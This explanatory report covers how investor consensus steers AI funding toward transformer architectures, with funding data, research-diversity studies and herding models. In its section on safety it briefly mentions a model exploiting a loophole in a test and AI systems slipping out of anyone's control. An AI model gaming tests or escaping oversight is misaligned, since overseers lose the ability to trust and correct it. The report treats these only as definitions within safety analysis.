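# How investor consensus shapes which AI architectures get built and how safe they are

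## AI architectures and the investors who pay for them

An AI model's architecture is its basic design, which sets what its parts compute and how they connect. Nearly all leading language models share one architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that out of their own income, so the rest need outside money, which gives investors a say in which designs are tried at full scale.

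Most AI investors currently back the same technical approach. This is known as investor consensus. They may have reached it by looking at the same evidence or by copying one another. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether it helps or harms their work.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a large set of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The architecture determines which units connect and what calculation each one performs. Training then adjusts the weights to improve the outputs.

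The model's software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The original design, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used 512 numbers per vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two main things.

It begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the keys of the others to get a score for each pair, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

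Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d_k is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns scores into proportions. When the layer updates the vector for "it" in the sentence "The fund sold its shares because it needed cash", a large proportion may come from "fund", so that the new vector carries information about the fund. After attention, a small network processes each token's vector separately, and the result goes to the next layer.

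After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes through the model.

Training is much more parallel because the full passage already exists, so the model can compute its predictions for every position at once. Recurrent networks, the previous standard, carried a running summary from each word to the next and had to finish one step before starting another. The transformer removed that bottleneck and so made far better use of graphics chips. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips, and it beat the best earlier results in English–German translation. But attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly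 quadruples the computation attention requires.

### What counts as a different architecture

Most of what companies call a new approach to AI doesn't change the architecture. Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into stages in which developers collect and clean data, pre-train a model on it, refine the model in post-training, combine it with other software into a product, release the product and keep updating it. A change at any of these stages can matter a great deal. For example, "reasoning" models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers produced them mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and by using more computing power for each answer. The underlying network could remain a transformer. ChatGPT is a product that adds web access, filters and a chat window to one or more models.

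A paradigm is an architecture together with the usual way of training and improving it. Today's paradigm is large transformers trained on text and then by reinforcement learning. A company can leave the paradigm without leaving the architecture, and several neolabs have done so. Neolabs are research-led AI startups, mostly founded since 2024, that raise large sums to pursue their own technical approaches. Radical Ventures, a venture firm that has backed World Labs, Cohere and other model developers, lists reinforcement learning in simulators and continual learning among the directions that neolabs pursue. Continual learning means that a model keeps updating its weights while in use. Both directions mainly change how a model learns.

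State-space models replace attention itself. They carry a hidden state of fixed size and update it at each token, as older recurrent networks did, but they can process tokens in parallel during training. Because the state doesn't grow with the text, long texts take less computation. But a fixed-size state also loses detail, and pure state-space models do worse at retrieving precise information from earlier in a text, according to *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025).

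Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent or state-space ones. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in which three-quarters of the layers were recurrent, and compared it with a very similar transformer. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. The comparison is unusually well controlled, though the model is small by current standards. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), also a hybrid, has 120 billion parameters. Even so, Merrill and colleagues see no consensus among developers that the advantages of hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching.

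Diffusion language models start with a sequence of masked or random tokens and refine it over several passes, changing many tokens at once. They can produce thousands of tokens per second, and many of these models can correct their earlier mistakes. Diffusion is a technique for training a network and sampling from it, and Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) say in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that it does not specify an architecture. Google, for example, made its Gemma Diffusion model by continuing to train an ordinary Gemma language model.

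World models predict how an environment will change, which is useful for robots and for planning. Some generate the future as video. Others, called joint-embedding predictive architectures, predict an abstract description of the next state instead of its pixels, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained one of these with only 15 million parameters on a single graphics chip in a few hours, and it planned movements in simulated control tasks.

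Energy-based models give a whole candidate answer a single score, its energy, which is low when the parts fit together. To answer a question, the software searches for a candidate with low energy. The model assigns a candidate x with energy E(x) a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)). The category is loose. Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that ordinary token-by-token language models fit the same formula. The network that computes the energy can also be a transformer, as in the energy-based transformers that *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) builds on.

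Of the designs commonly called alternative architectures, only state-space and hybrid models necessarily replace some or all of the transformer's central calculation. An investor in a diffusion company is betting against the usual way of generating text, but is quite possibly still backing the transformer, because a diffusion model can be built on one.

### How venture capital works

Venture capital is money invested in young private companies in exchange for shares. A venture firm raises a fund from limited partners, mostly pension funds, endowments and wealthy individuals, who choose a firm largely on its reputation. The firm's managers pick the companies, charge the limited partners a yearly fee, often around 2% of the fund, and keep a share of the profits, often around 20%. A typical fund lasts about ten years, so its managers look for companies whose shares they can sell within that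 time.

A startup usually raises money in successive rounds. In each round, new investors agree on a price for the company and buy newly issued shares. If the price has risen, the earlier investors have gained, but only on paper. The price need not reflect sales or even a finished product. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever announced in June 2024, raised $1 billion within four months. Less than a year after that, investors valued it at $32 billion, though Radical Ventures notes that it still had no public roadmap.

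Most startups return little or nothing, so a few successes have to make up for the losses on the rest. Consider a hypothetical fund that puts $10 million into each of twenty companies. If ten fail and nine just return the original stake, the fund gets back $90 million. To triple the $200 million it invested, it needs $510 million from the last company, or 51 times its $10 million stake. A fund manager therefore cares less about the chance of a modest success than about how big the biggest success could be. Radical Ventures describes bets on neolabs the same way, saying that most will not reach the frontier but one that does could justify a whole portfolio.

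Investors turn paper gains into money through an exit, usually when a larger company buys the startup or when the startup lists its shares on a stock market. In AI, a large company sometimes takes on a startup's researchers and technology without a normal acquisition, and Radical Ventures warns that such deals can limit what investors receive or leave them out altogether. Because the firm owns stakes in several of the companies it writes about, its enthusiasm for neolabs should be discounted somewhat, but its warnings about how investors lose money are more persuasive.

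### Other sources of money

Venture funds alone can rarely cover the computing bill. According to Radical Ventures, computing power takes well over half of a neolab's spending. Startups have therefore also raised money from the companies that sell them chips and cloud services. Cloud companies partnered early with frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, invests in model developers more actively than any venture firm in Radical's tally. These suppliers can profit from a startup that never earns anything for its shareholders, if the startup buys enough chips or cloud services.

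Lenders finance data centres and the chips inside them. They receive interest but no extra return if the borrower does very well, so they want steady revenue or equipment they could resell. Shareholders in listed companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for AI less directly, because those companies spend profits on it that they could have paid out. Shareholders who dislike the spending can sell their shares, and a falling share price puts pressure on management.

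Governments and philanthropists do not need a financial return. Governments fund university research, provide public supercomputers and buy AI systems for their own use. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit set up by the philanthropist and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, led the work on Olmo Hybrid. Their money can pay for architecture comparisons that no company has a commercial reason to publish, though usually at a much smaller scale than a frontier lab's training runs.

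### Three kinds of agreement

Investors can agree that AI is worth funding, that certain companies will win, or that one architecture is right. People often confuse these beliefs because, until recently, a large investment in OpenAI reflected all three.

Investors can back an AI company without taking a view on its architecture. A fund that backs a neolab thinks AI is worth the money and doubts that the current leaders are the only labs that can succeed, but it may or may not doubt the transformer. A shareholder in a frontier lab may have no opinion about architecture and simply trust the lab's researchers to switch if something better turns up. Nvidia invests across the industry while training its own hybrid models.

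Radical Ventures traces the consensus to OpenAI's decision to scale up the transformer, a bet that most people considered settled once ChatGPT succeeded. The firm describes the bet as a belief that capability would come from size and data rather than clever design. Strictly, that is a belief about scale. The transformer made scale affordable at the time, but its success does not show that another design would have failed with the same budget.

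These distinctions affect what funding data can prove. Investment figures show how much money goes into AI and which companies receive it, but they show which architectures the money supports only if the reader knows what those companies build. Bengio and colleagues point out that the public knows little about how most of the advanced models are made. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the developer of a closed model has replaced some of its attention layers.

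### What safety means

Safety here covers accidents, misaligned behaviour, misuse, and people's ability to inspect and stop a system. An accident is a plain failure, such as a fabricated fact in a medical summary or faulty code that takes down a service. Misuse is the deliberate use of a working system to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines alignment as making or changing AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values". A misaligned system may be competent at something its developers did not want. In a mild case, a model exploits a loophole in a test instead of doing the task. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

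Being able to inspect and stop a system helps guard against the other problems. Casper and Mindermann include interruptibility, legibility and human oversight in their principles for AI agents (systems that act with little supervision). They also want developers to keep chains of thought honest and readable so that people can monitor them. Another way to inspect a system is interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

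Some safety methods depend more on a model's architecture than others. A filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon runs outside the model, so it could work with almost any design. Interpretability tools analyze the model's internal calculations, and a new architecture may make some of these tools useless. Monitoring a chain of thought requires a model that does enough of its reasoning in words.

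The main question is whether investors' concentration on one architecture makes advanced AI safer or more dangerous. The argument that it makes AI safer is that researchers have only one kind of system to understand, can predict its behaviour better with each generation, and may be able to use one company's tools at another. The argument that it makes AI more dangerous is that a flaw in the shared design may appear everywhere at once, while designs that might have been easier to control never get the funding needed to test them. Companies using the same design also have little to compete on except speed and scale. Both arguments assume that investment is concentrated in one architecture and a handful of companies.

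## How concentrated AI funding and research are

In the first half of 2026, venture investors put $412.7 billion into US companies, and $355.9 billion of it (86%) went to AI companies, according to the data company PitchBook (2026). AI companies accounted for only 43% of the deals, so their rounds were far larger on average than those of other startups. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of the money.

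### Funding by sector and company

AI's share of US venture money has risen every year since 2016. The table shows PitchBook's totals, in billions of dollars, for selected years. The shares and the last column are calculated from those totals.

| Period | All US venture deals | AI deals | AI share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83.7 | 12.3 | 15% | 71.4 |
| 2019 | 156.3 | 38.3 | 25% | 118.0 |
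| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 34% | 237.4 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% | 95.6 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% | 99.4 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% | 110.2 |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% | 56.8 |

Since 2023, AI funding has multiplied, while investors have kept putting roughly $100 billion a year into everything else. Smaller startups as a group are also raising about as much as before, but they are now a small part of a much bigger total. Rounds under $100 million brought in about $94 billion in all of 2024 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, while their share of the money fell from 44% to 12.5%.

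Much of the growth went to two companies. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports that startups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Crunchbase, another data company. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion of that, or 43%. Essentially all of their total came from three rounds: OpenAI's $122 billion and Anthropic's $30.6 billion in the first quarter, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026), and Anthropic's $65 billion in May.

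Without those three rounds, AI would still have received about 71% of US venture money. Its share was similar in the third quarter, which had no rounds of that size. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts US deals for the first three quarters at $515.8 billion, with 82.7% going to AI. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves AI with about 69% of the third-quarter total, provided that PitchBook did not revise its earlier numbers. Worldwide, AI received $102 billion of the $159 billion invested that quarter, or 64%, according to Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

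Funding was also less concentrated in the third quarter. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, and together they received about a third of all funding, compared with 53% for 16 such rounds in the second quarter. Half of the third quarter's money went to companies that started in 2022 or later, so investors are willing to back newcomers, at least within AI.

AI companies received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, $258.7 billion out of $427.1 billion, according to the broadest full-year count, the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. About three-quarters of the AI money went to companies in the United States. The average AI deal was $35.8 million, but the median was $5 million. The five largest deals totaled nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of all AI venture capital.

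Venture fundraising is also concentrated. Three firms (Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund) raised 48% of the $72.4 billion that venture firms took in from limited partners in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026). A few dozen partners at these three firms therefore decide where a large part of the new money goes.

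### What the figures include and leave out

The definitions behind AI funding figures can include almost any software company. PitchBook's list of the most valuable US startups puts Stripe, which processes payments, and Polymarket, where people bet on future events, under AI and machine learning. The OECD identifies AI companies using categories from the data provider Preqin and an automated keyword search of company descriptions. A startup that builds accounting software on someone else's language model can be counted in full, just like one that trains its own. The 86% figure is therefore an upper estimate of the share of money going to AI development.

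The OECD's "generative AI" category is too narrow to measure how much funding went to developers of language models. It covers only $35.3 billion in 2025, or 14% of AI venture capital. The five largest AI deals of that year totaled much more than that, so the category must leave out at least one of them. Companies in IT infrastructure and hosting received $109.3 billion, which suggests that much of the money behind language models is classified under other labels.

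Announced rounds can include money that investors had already committed, so adding them up may count the same commitment twice. Investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion before the round, according to PitchBook, which warns that many of the largest rounds include earlier commitments or pay out in instalments. Removing that $15 billion from both Crunchbase's world total and the two labs' part of it lowers the labs' share only from 43% to 41%.

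Some published figures are probably wrong. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* cites PitchBook for the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture dollars committed to US startups in the first half of 2026. The two labs' $217 billion is 53% of PitchBook's total for all US startups and 61% of the total for AI startups, so someone most likely divided by the AI total by mistake.

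The data companies disagree with one another as well, though not by enough to change the conclusion. KPMG's world total for the third quarter, reported in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), is 7% higher than Crunchbase's. Totals also grow after publication as late reports come in. Crunchbase put the second quarter at $205 billion in July, but the 25% fall it reported for the third quarter in October implies about $212 billion.

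The biggest omission from venture capital data is what large companies spend on their own research. Alphabet pays for Google DeepMind and Meta trains models in-house, and neither needs a venture round. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment by companies and governments within the European Union could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI companies raised worldwide that year. The estimate covers much more than research, but it shows how little of total AI investment appears in venture data. A large company could run a serious programme on a new architecture and it would not show up in those figures.

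### An estimate by architecture

All of these figures divide the money by sector or by company. To estimate how it divides by architecture, the best starting point is the data from Radical Ventures, which groups model developers by what they are trying to build. Frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion in total. Neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised about $15 billion, and this group includes teams that broke away from frontier labs, developers of world models and companies with other novel approaches. Their share of the combined sum is:

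15 / (400 + 15) ≈ 3.6%

The frontier-lab total looks plausible. PitchBook credits OpenAI with $181.9 billion raised to date and Anthropic with $124.3 billion, which leaves a little over $90 billion for xAI and any other labs in the group. The neolab total depends more on which companies are included. Radical Ventures counts about $40 billion for all neolabs, and the difference presumably went to companies with narrower aims, such as biology or robotics. Using the $40 billion figure raises the neolab share to 40 / 440, or about 9%.

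These percentages describe companies that say they are trying something different. The share that funds a different architecture could well be smaller, because neolabs that work on reinforcement learning or diffusion may still use transformers. If, for illustration, a third of the $15 billion supported networks that replace the transformer's central calculation, the share would be only 1.2%. Nobody has published the real fraction.

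But frontier labs may also be working on alternatives. If they spent just 4% of their $400 billion on other architectures, that would be $16 billion, more than the neolabs in the narrower group have raised altogether. We can't tell how much they actually spend, because they don't publish budgets at that level of detail. Even if a lab had quietly moved to a hybrid design, the money it raised would still be counted here as transformer funding.

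Radical Ventures invests in many of the neolabs it counts, so it has a reason to present them as a large and fast-growing category. This makes their low share more convincing, because a generous count would raise that share.

The share is also changing quickly. By Radical Ventures' figures, neolabs raised more than half of their money in the latest two quarters covered. Safe Superintelligence then raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times, equal to a third of the $15 billion neolab total. If Radical's undated analysis came before that round, the 3.6% share should already be nearer 5%.

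Probably more than 90% of the money in these two groups went to companies whose main business is large language models. Outsiders don't have the information needed to show that 96% or 99% of AI investment supports transformers.

### Diversity in research papers

Researchers usually name their methods in their papers, so papers can reveal more about architecture than funding rounds do. The best-known study of diversity in AI research, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022), predates ChatGPT. It draws on all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before formal review. Klinger and colleagues took about 89,000 papers from four core AI categories and used the typical vocabulary of those papers to find AI research in other fields. They also matched papers to their authors' employers to compare companies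 with universities.

The researchers then sorted the papers by subject with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. They removed 193 of the 750 resulting topics because they were too general or too hard to interpret. Each paper received a mix of the remaining topics, such as 60% image recognition and 40% privacy.

To measure diversity, Klinger and colleagues used three types of measure. The simplest type looks at how evenly research is spread across topics. One version is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists also use for market concentration:

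H = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. Two topics with half the research each give H = 0.5, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.82, so a higher number means less diversity. The Rao–Stirling index also takes into account how different the topics are:

R = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over pairs of topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. Two equally popular topics score 0.25 if the distance is 1, but only 0.05 if it is 0.2. Weitzman's measure adds up distances and ignores popularity, so a field in which nearly everyone works on deep learning can score high on it if a few people still work on very unusual topics.

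Klinger and colleagues concluded that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though the field was growing very fast. About 60% of the AI papers in their collection appeared after 2018. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than purely academic research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did relatively less work on other AI methods, on ethics and on applications such as health.

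The finding is somewhat weaker than the title suggests, because it shows stagnation rather than decline. The researchers acknowledge that companies' research may also look narrower than it is, since companies keep some of their applied work secret. The main limitation here is that the finding concerns the diversity of topics, not of architectures. A paper on translation and a paper on protein structure add to the diversity of topics even if both use a transformer.

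*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) measured architecture more directly, using a language model to identify the type of architecture from the titles and abstracts of 39,116 language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022. Recurrent networks peaked at 43% of papers in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from zero to 47%. To check the automated labels, two people labelled about 100 abstracts by whether the method relied on recurrence. The automated labels agreed with the final human labels in 74% of cases, or 88% excluding off-topic papers.

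By this measure, language research in 2022 was hardly more concentrated on the transformer than it had been on recurrent networks six years earlier. Researchers abandoned recurrent networks within those six years, which is some evidence that a dominant architecture isn't permanent. But switching was much cheaper when researchers could train a leading model in days on eight chips.

The series ends just as ChatGPT appeared, and later counts suggest that concentration has increased since. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that papers on large language models at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing, rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. The number of papers on many older, task-specific topics stagnated, while new specialities appeared within language-model research, including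 retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. A topic-based measure could count these specialities as growing diversity even when nearly all researchers work on the same kind of model.

AI's share of computer science publications also grew from 40% in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, to over 55% in 2025, according to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026). AI gained researchers from other areas every year, while theory and computer systems lost them. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which tracks 150 AI topics, suggests that the growth of deep learning has overshadowed other subjects, consistent with Klinger and colleagues' earlier finding.

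### Diversity in released models

Downloads show which published designs people use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models with public weights. They counted each user once a day per model. Trained annotators recorded the architectures of 2,875 popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

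Before late 2022, 76.8% of downloads were of encoder-only text transformers, which turn text into numbers for search or classification and don't generate text. Diffusion networks then jumped from under 1% of downloads to 20% within a year. This apparent gain in diversity followed the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so it mostly reflects people using open models for a new task. It is weak evidence about whether the transformer has competition in language.

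More recently, mixture-of-experts models' share of total downloads has grown sevenfold. In these models, each token passes through only some parts of the network, which saves computation. Most are transformers with a modified layer, so their growth adds variety within the dominant architecture.

The mix of developers changed much more than the mix of architectures. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of model downloads before late 2022, but by 2025 developers outside the top 20 had more than half, up from about 20%. Many of the newcomers compress, adapt or repackage models that someone else trained, according to Longpre and colleagues. The number of developers could therefore grow greatly while the number of widely used architectures hardly changed.

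## Why investors converge on the same bet

An investor considering an AI company can usually see who else has backed it, but not what those backers learned before they decided. If ten respected firms have backed companies that build on transformers, an eleventh has some reason to follow them even when its own research favours a different choice. Economists have shown that this reasoning can lead a whole market to the wrong choice without anyone being careless. Career worries and the way venture funds make money also push investors towards the same companies. But investors also agree when they have all seen the same good evidence, and there is plenty of good evidence for backing companies that build on transformers.

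### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people ignore what they know and copy those who chose before them. Banerjee (1992), in *A simple model of herd behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, such as the result of their own research, that is right with probability p. Each also sees all earlier decisions but not the signals behind them.

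Suppose investors decide in turn whether to back a new architecture, and each investor's research is right 70% of the time. The first investor has only their own research, so they follow it. The second can work out from that decision what the first investor's research found. If the second investor's own research agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out, and in the model the second investor tosses a coin.

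If the first two investors both invest, the third knows that the first one's research was favourable and that the second one's probably was too, which puts the chance that the architecture is good at about 75%. If the third investor's own research is unfavourable, that chance falls only to 57%, so the third invests either way. The fourth investor realises this, learns nothing from the third one's decision, and is therefore in the same position. The fourth and everyone afterwards also invest regardless of their own research.

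The cascade can just as easily go the wrong way. If the architecture is in fact good, the first investor still rejects it 30% of the time. The second then also rejects it if their research is wrong (30%), or if it is right and they lose the coin toss (35%). The chance that both reject a good architecture is therefore 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The chance that both accept it is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, and the third investor starts again as if nobody had chosen. The chance that the cascade eventually settles on the wrong choice is:

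0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 24.7%

For any p, the formula is (1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²). The table compares the result with the error rates of one investor acting alone and of eleven investors who share their research and decide by majority.

| Accuracy of each investor's research | One investor is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Majority of eleven is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 37% |
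| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |

A hundred investors in a cascade are only slightly more reliable than one, because almost all their research goes unused. Outsiders can easily miss this. Eyster and Rabin, in *Rational and Naive Herding*, studied people who assume that each earlier person acted only on private information. Someone who makes this mistake and sees ten investors in a row back the architecture would put the chance that it is good at 99.98%, when the correct figure in this example is still 75%.

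Real investors don't behave quite like this, because they talk to one another and often invest together, so they share some of their research. Prices can also discourage copying, since a popular investment becomes expensive. However, Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews theories in which cascades occur in financial markets anyway. A startup's price normally changes only when it raises money, and sceptics have few ways to bet against it, so prices probably correct investors' mistakes more slowly in venture capital than in the stock market.

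Following others can also work well if the right people go first. *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online* (2023) found that herds on an online lending platform tended to choose successful projects when they were led by lenders with good track records, and were more likely to choose failures when the leaders had worse records.

Cascades are fragile because they depend on what a few early people knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a little new public information can reverse one, and they use this to explain fads and crashes. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) applies the same idea in a model of the whole economy. Rational investors watch one another invest in a new technology of unknown quality. If the technology turns out to be unproductive, their herding can produce a boom followed by a bust.

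### Reputation

Managers may also follow others to protect their careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Skilled managers receive useful information and unskilled ones receive noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is skilled. Employers later judge both managers by their choices and the results.

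Scharfstein and Stein assumed that skilled managers tend to receive the same information, even when it is misleading. If two managers disagree, employers suspect that at least one is unskilled. If they make the same mistake, they may both be skilled but unlucky. The second manager to decide may therefore copy the first, despite having information against the investment, because a mistake hurts a manager's reputation less when the other manager made it too.

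In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers generally herd even without this assumption. Their argument can be applied to an unusual AI design with a 45% chance of working. Backers gain $2 for every $1 invested if it works and lose the $1 if it doesn't. A manager's information is right 65% of the time, on average across skilled and unskilled managers.

The first manager gets bad news, which lowers the chance of success to 31%, and sensibly declines. The second gets good news, which brings the chance back to 45%, so investing would now earn 35 cents per dollar on average. But employers in this model reward managers for correctly predicting whether a project will succeed, regardless of how much money it would make. Failure is still more likely than success, so the second manager also declines.

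Most alternative architectures are unlikely to succeed, so this kind of caution could keep investors from funding them even when they are worth trying. It should affect venture capital less than most industries, because limited partners expect the majority of a fund's companies to disappoint. A manager would probably find it harder to explain why the fund owned no shares in the decade's most successful company than to explain one strange failure.

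Reputation can also affect when managers give up on a project. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev) models managers who keep bad projects going because closing them would look like an admission of poor judgment. When a common shock forces some projects to close, other managers close theirs too, to blend in, which makes the bust bigger. Fairly minor bad news about AI could therefore lead investors to withdraw a lot of money.

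### Pressure from limited partners

According to PitchBook analyst Kyle Stanford's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), about 80% of venture investments return no more than the money put in, and fewer than 5% return 20 times as much or more. Every venture fund therefore depends on a few winners, and a large fund has fewer companies to choose from because only very large successes matter to it. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, was preparing a $10 billion fund in late 2025. To triple that money, its stakes would have to be worth $30 billion. If it owned 10% of each company, the companies would need a combined value of $300 billion. One frontier lab could be worth that much, while reaching the same total with $1 billion companies would take 300 of them.

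Limited partners also want to own the leading labs. According to Axios, venture firms have been promising them "access" rather than "picking". The firms promote their ability to obtain shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Limited partners have also favoured established firms, which raised three times as much as newer ones in the first nine months of 2025. Kyle Stanford attributes this preference to existing relationships and track records.

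Venture firms usually raise a new fund every two or three years, well before they can sell most of the companies in the previous one, so they have to show limited partners unfinished results. *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* documents that these results strongly affect fundraising, especially for managers with weaker reputations, and that managers respond by timing their sales or inflating their valuations. Shares in a lab improve a fund's results immediately if their price rises every few months, while a company with an unusual design may have nothing to show until after the firm's next fundraising.

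Investors also use past successes to justify new deals. Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "existence proofs" that venture capitalists cite when they invest in neolabs. The two companies prove that a new team can reach the frontier, but not how often that happens. Both got there by scaling transformers, so they are weak evidence that a lab with a different approach can reach the frontier too.

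Limited partners can't account for all of the concentration. Kyle Stanford notes that much of the money in the largest deals came from big technology companies. He also thinks AI is probably in a bubble, driven largely by envy and fear of missing out, though he accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic may still become major winners.

### Tests of herding in venture capital

Researchers have found clear evidence that venture capitalists crowd into the same investments, but they disagree about whether this is a mistake. In *Money chasing deals?*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) found that venture funds pay more for startups when more money flows into the funds. To test whether startups had simply become more promising, they controlled for each company's characteristics and for stock-market prices. They also used the money flowing into buyout funds, which mostly buy mature companies, to separate changes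 in the supply of money from changes in startup quality. The effect remained, and it was strongest in states with the most venture activity.

An investor who takes a lab's rising valuation as evidence of quality may partly be measuring how much money other investors had to spend. Chahine and Daher, in *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?*, found that startups also watch how much their most successful peers raise and learn to negotiate larger rounds. They do this more in hot markets, when investors rely on information that is easier to get.

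The most direct test of whether venture capitalists overreact is *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2005), who studied 2,179 venture firms that invested in 16,354 companies between 1975 and 1998. They reasoned that inexperienced firms should increase their investments the most if booms come from overreaction, but that if booms come from real opportunities, experienced firms should respond more, without their results getting worse.

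"Venture Capital Investment Cycles: The Impact of Public Markets" compares years when an industry had many stock-market listings with years when it had few. Highly experienced venture capital firms made 9.2% more investments in the busy years, while inexperienced firms made 1.2% fewer. Investments made in busy years were slightly less likely to succeed, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller for experienced firms. This is good evidence against the idea that newcomers chasing a trend mostly drive booms.

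But Gompers and colleagues left out 1999 and 2000, the height of the internet boom, and counted an investment as a success if the company went public, registered to do so, merged or was acquired. An investor can choose companies that succeed in this sense and still pay too much for them. *The performance of venture capital investments* looked at returns on individual deals and found that overinvestment was a recurring problem and that investing against the cycle earned the most. Both results can be right if venture capitalists recognise real opportunities and then bid prices up too far.

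Booms may also make venture money less useful for innovation. Gompers and Lerner (2003), in *Short-Term America Revisited?*, analysed patents in twenty US manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. The effect of venture capital on patenting was about 15% smaller in the 1% of industry-years with the most venture investment. One reason they give is that venture capitalists in a boom fund companies that are too similar. In the internet boom, they backed nine online pet food suppliers while promising work on advanced materials and energy technology went unfunded. The reduction is modest, but patent counts don't measure what researchers might have found in the fields that investors ignored.

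Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, measured how well venture capitalists choose companies, using data on 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. For each investor, they built 1,000 random portfolios by replacing every company with one from the same year, industry and region. Real portfolios were no more likely than random ones to achieve very high results, but they were about two percentage points less likely to contain only companies that failed to raise another round.

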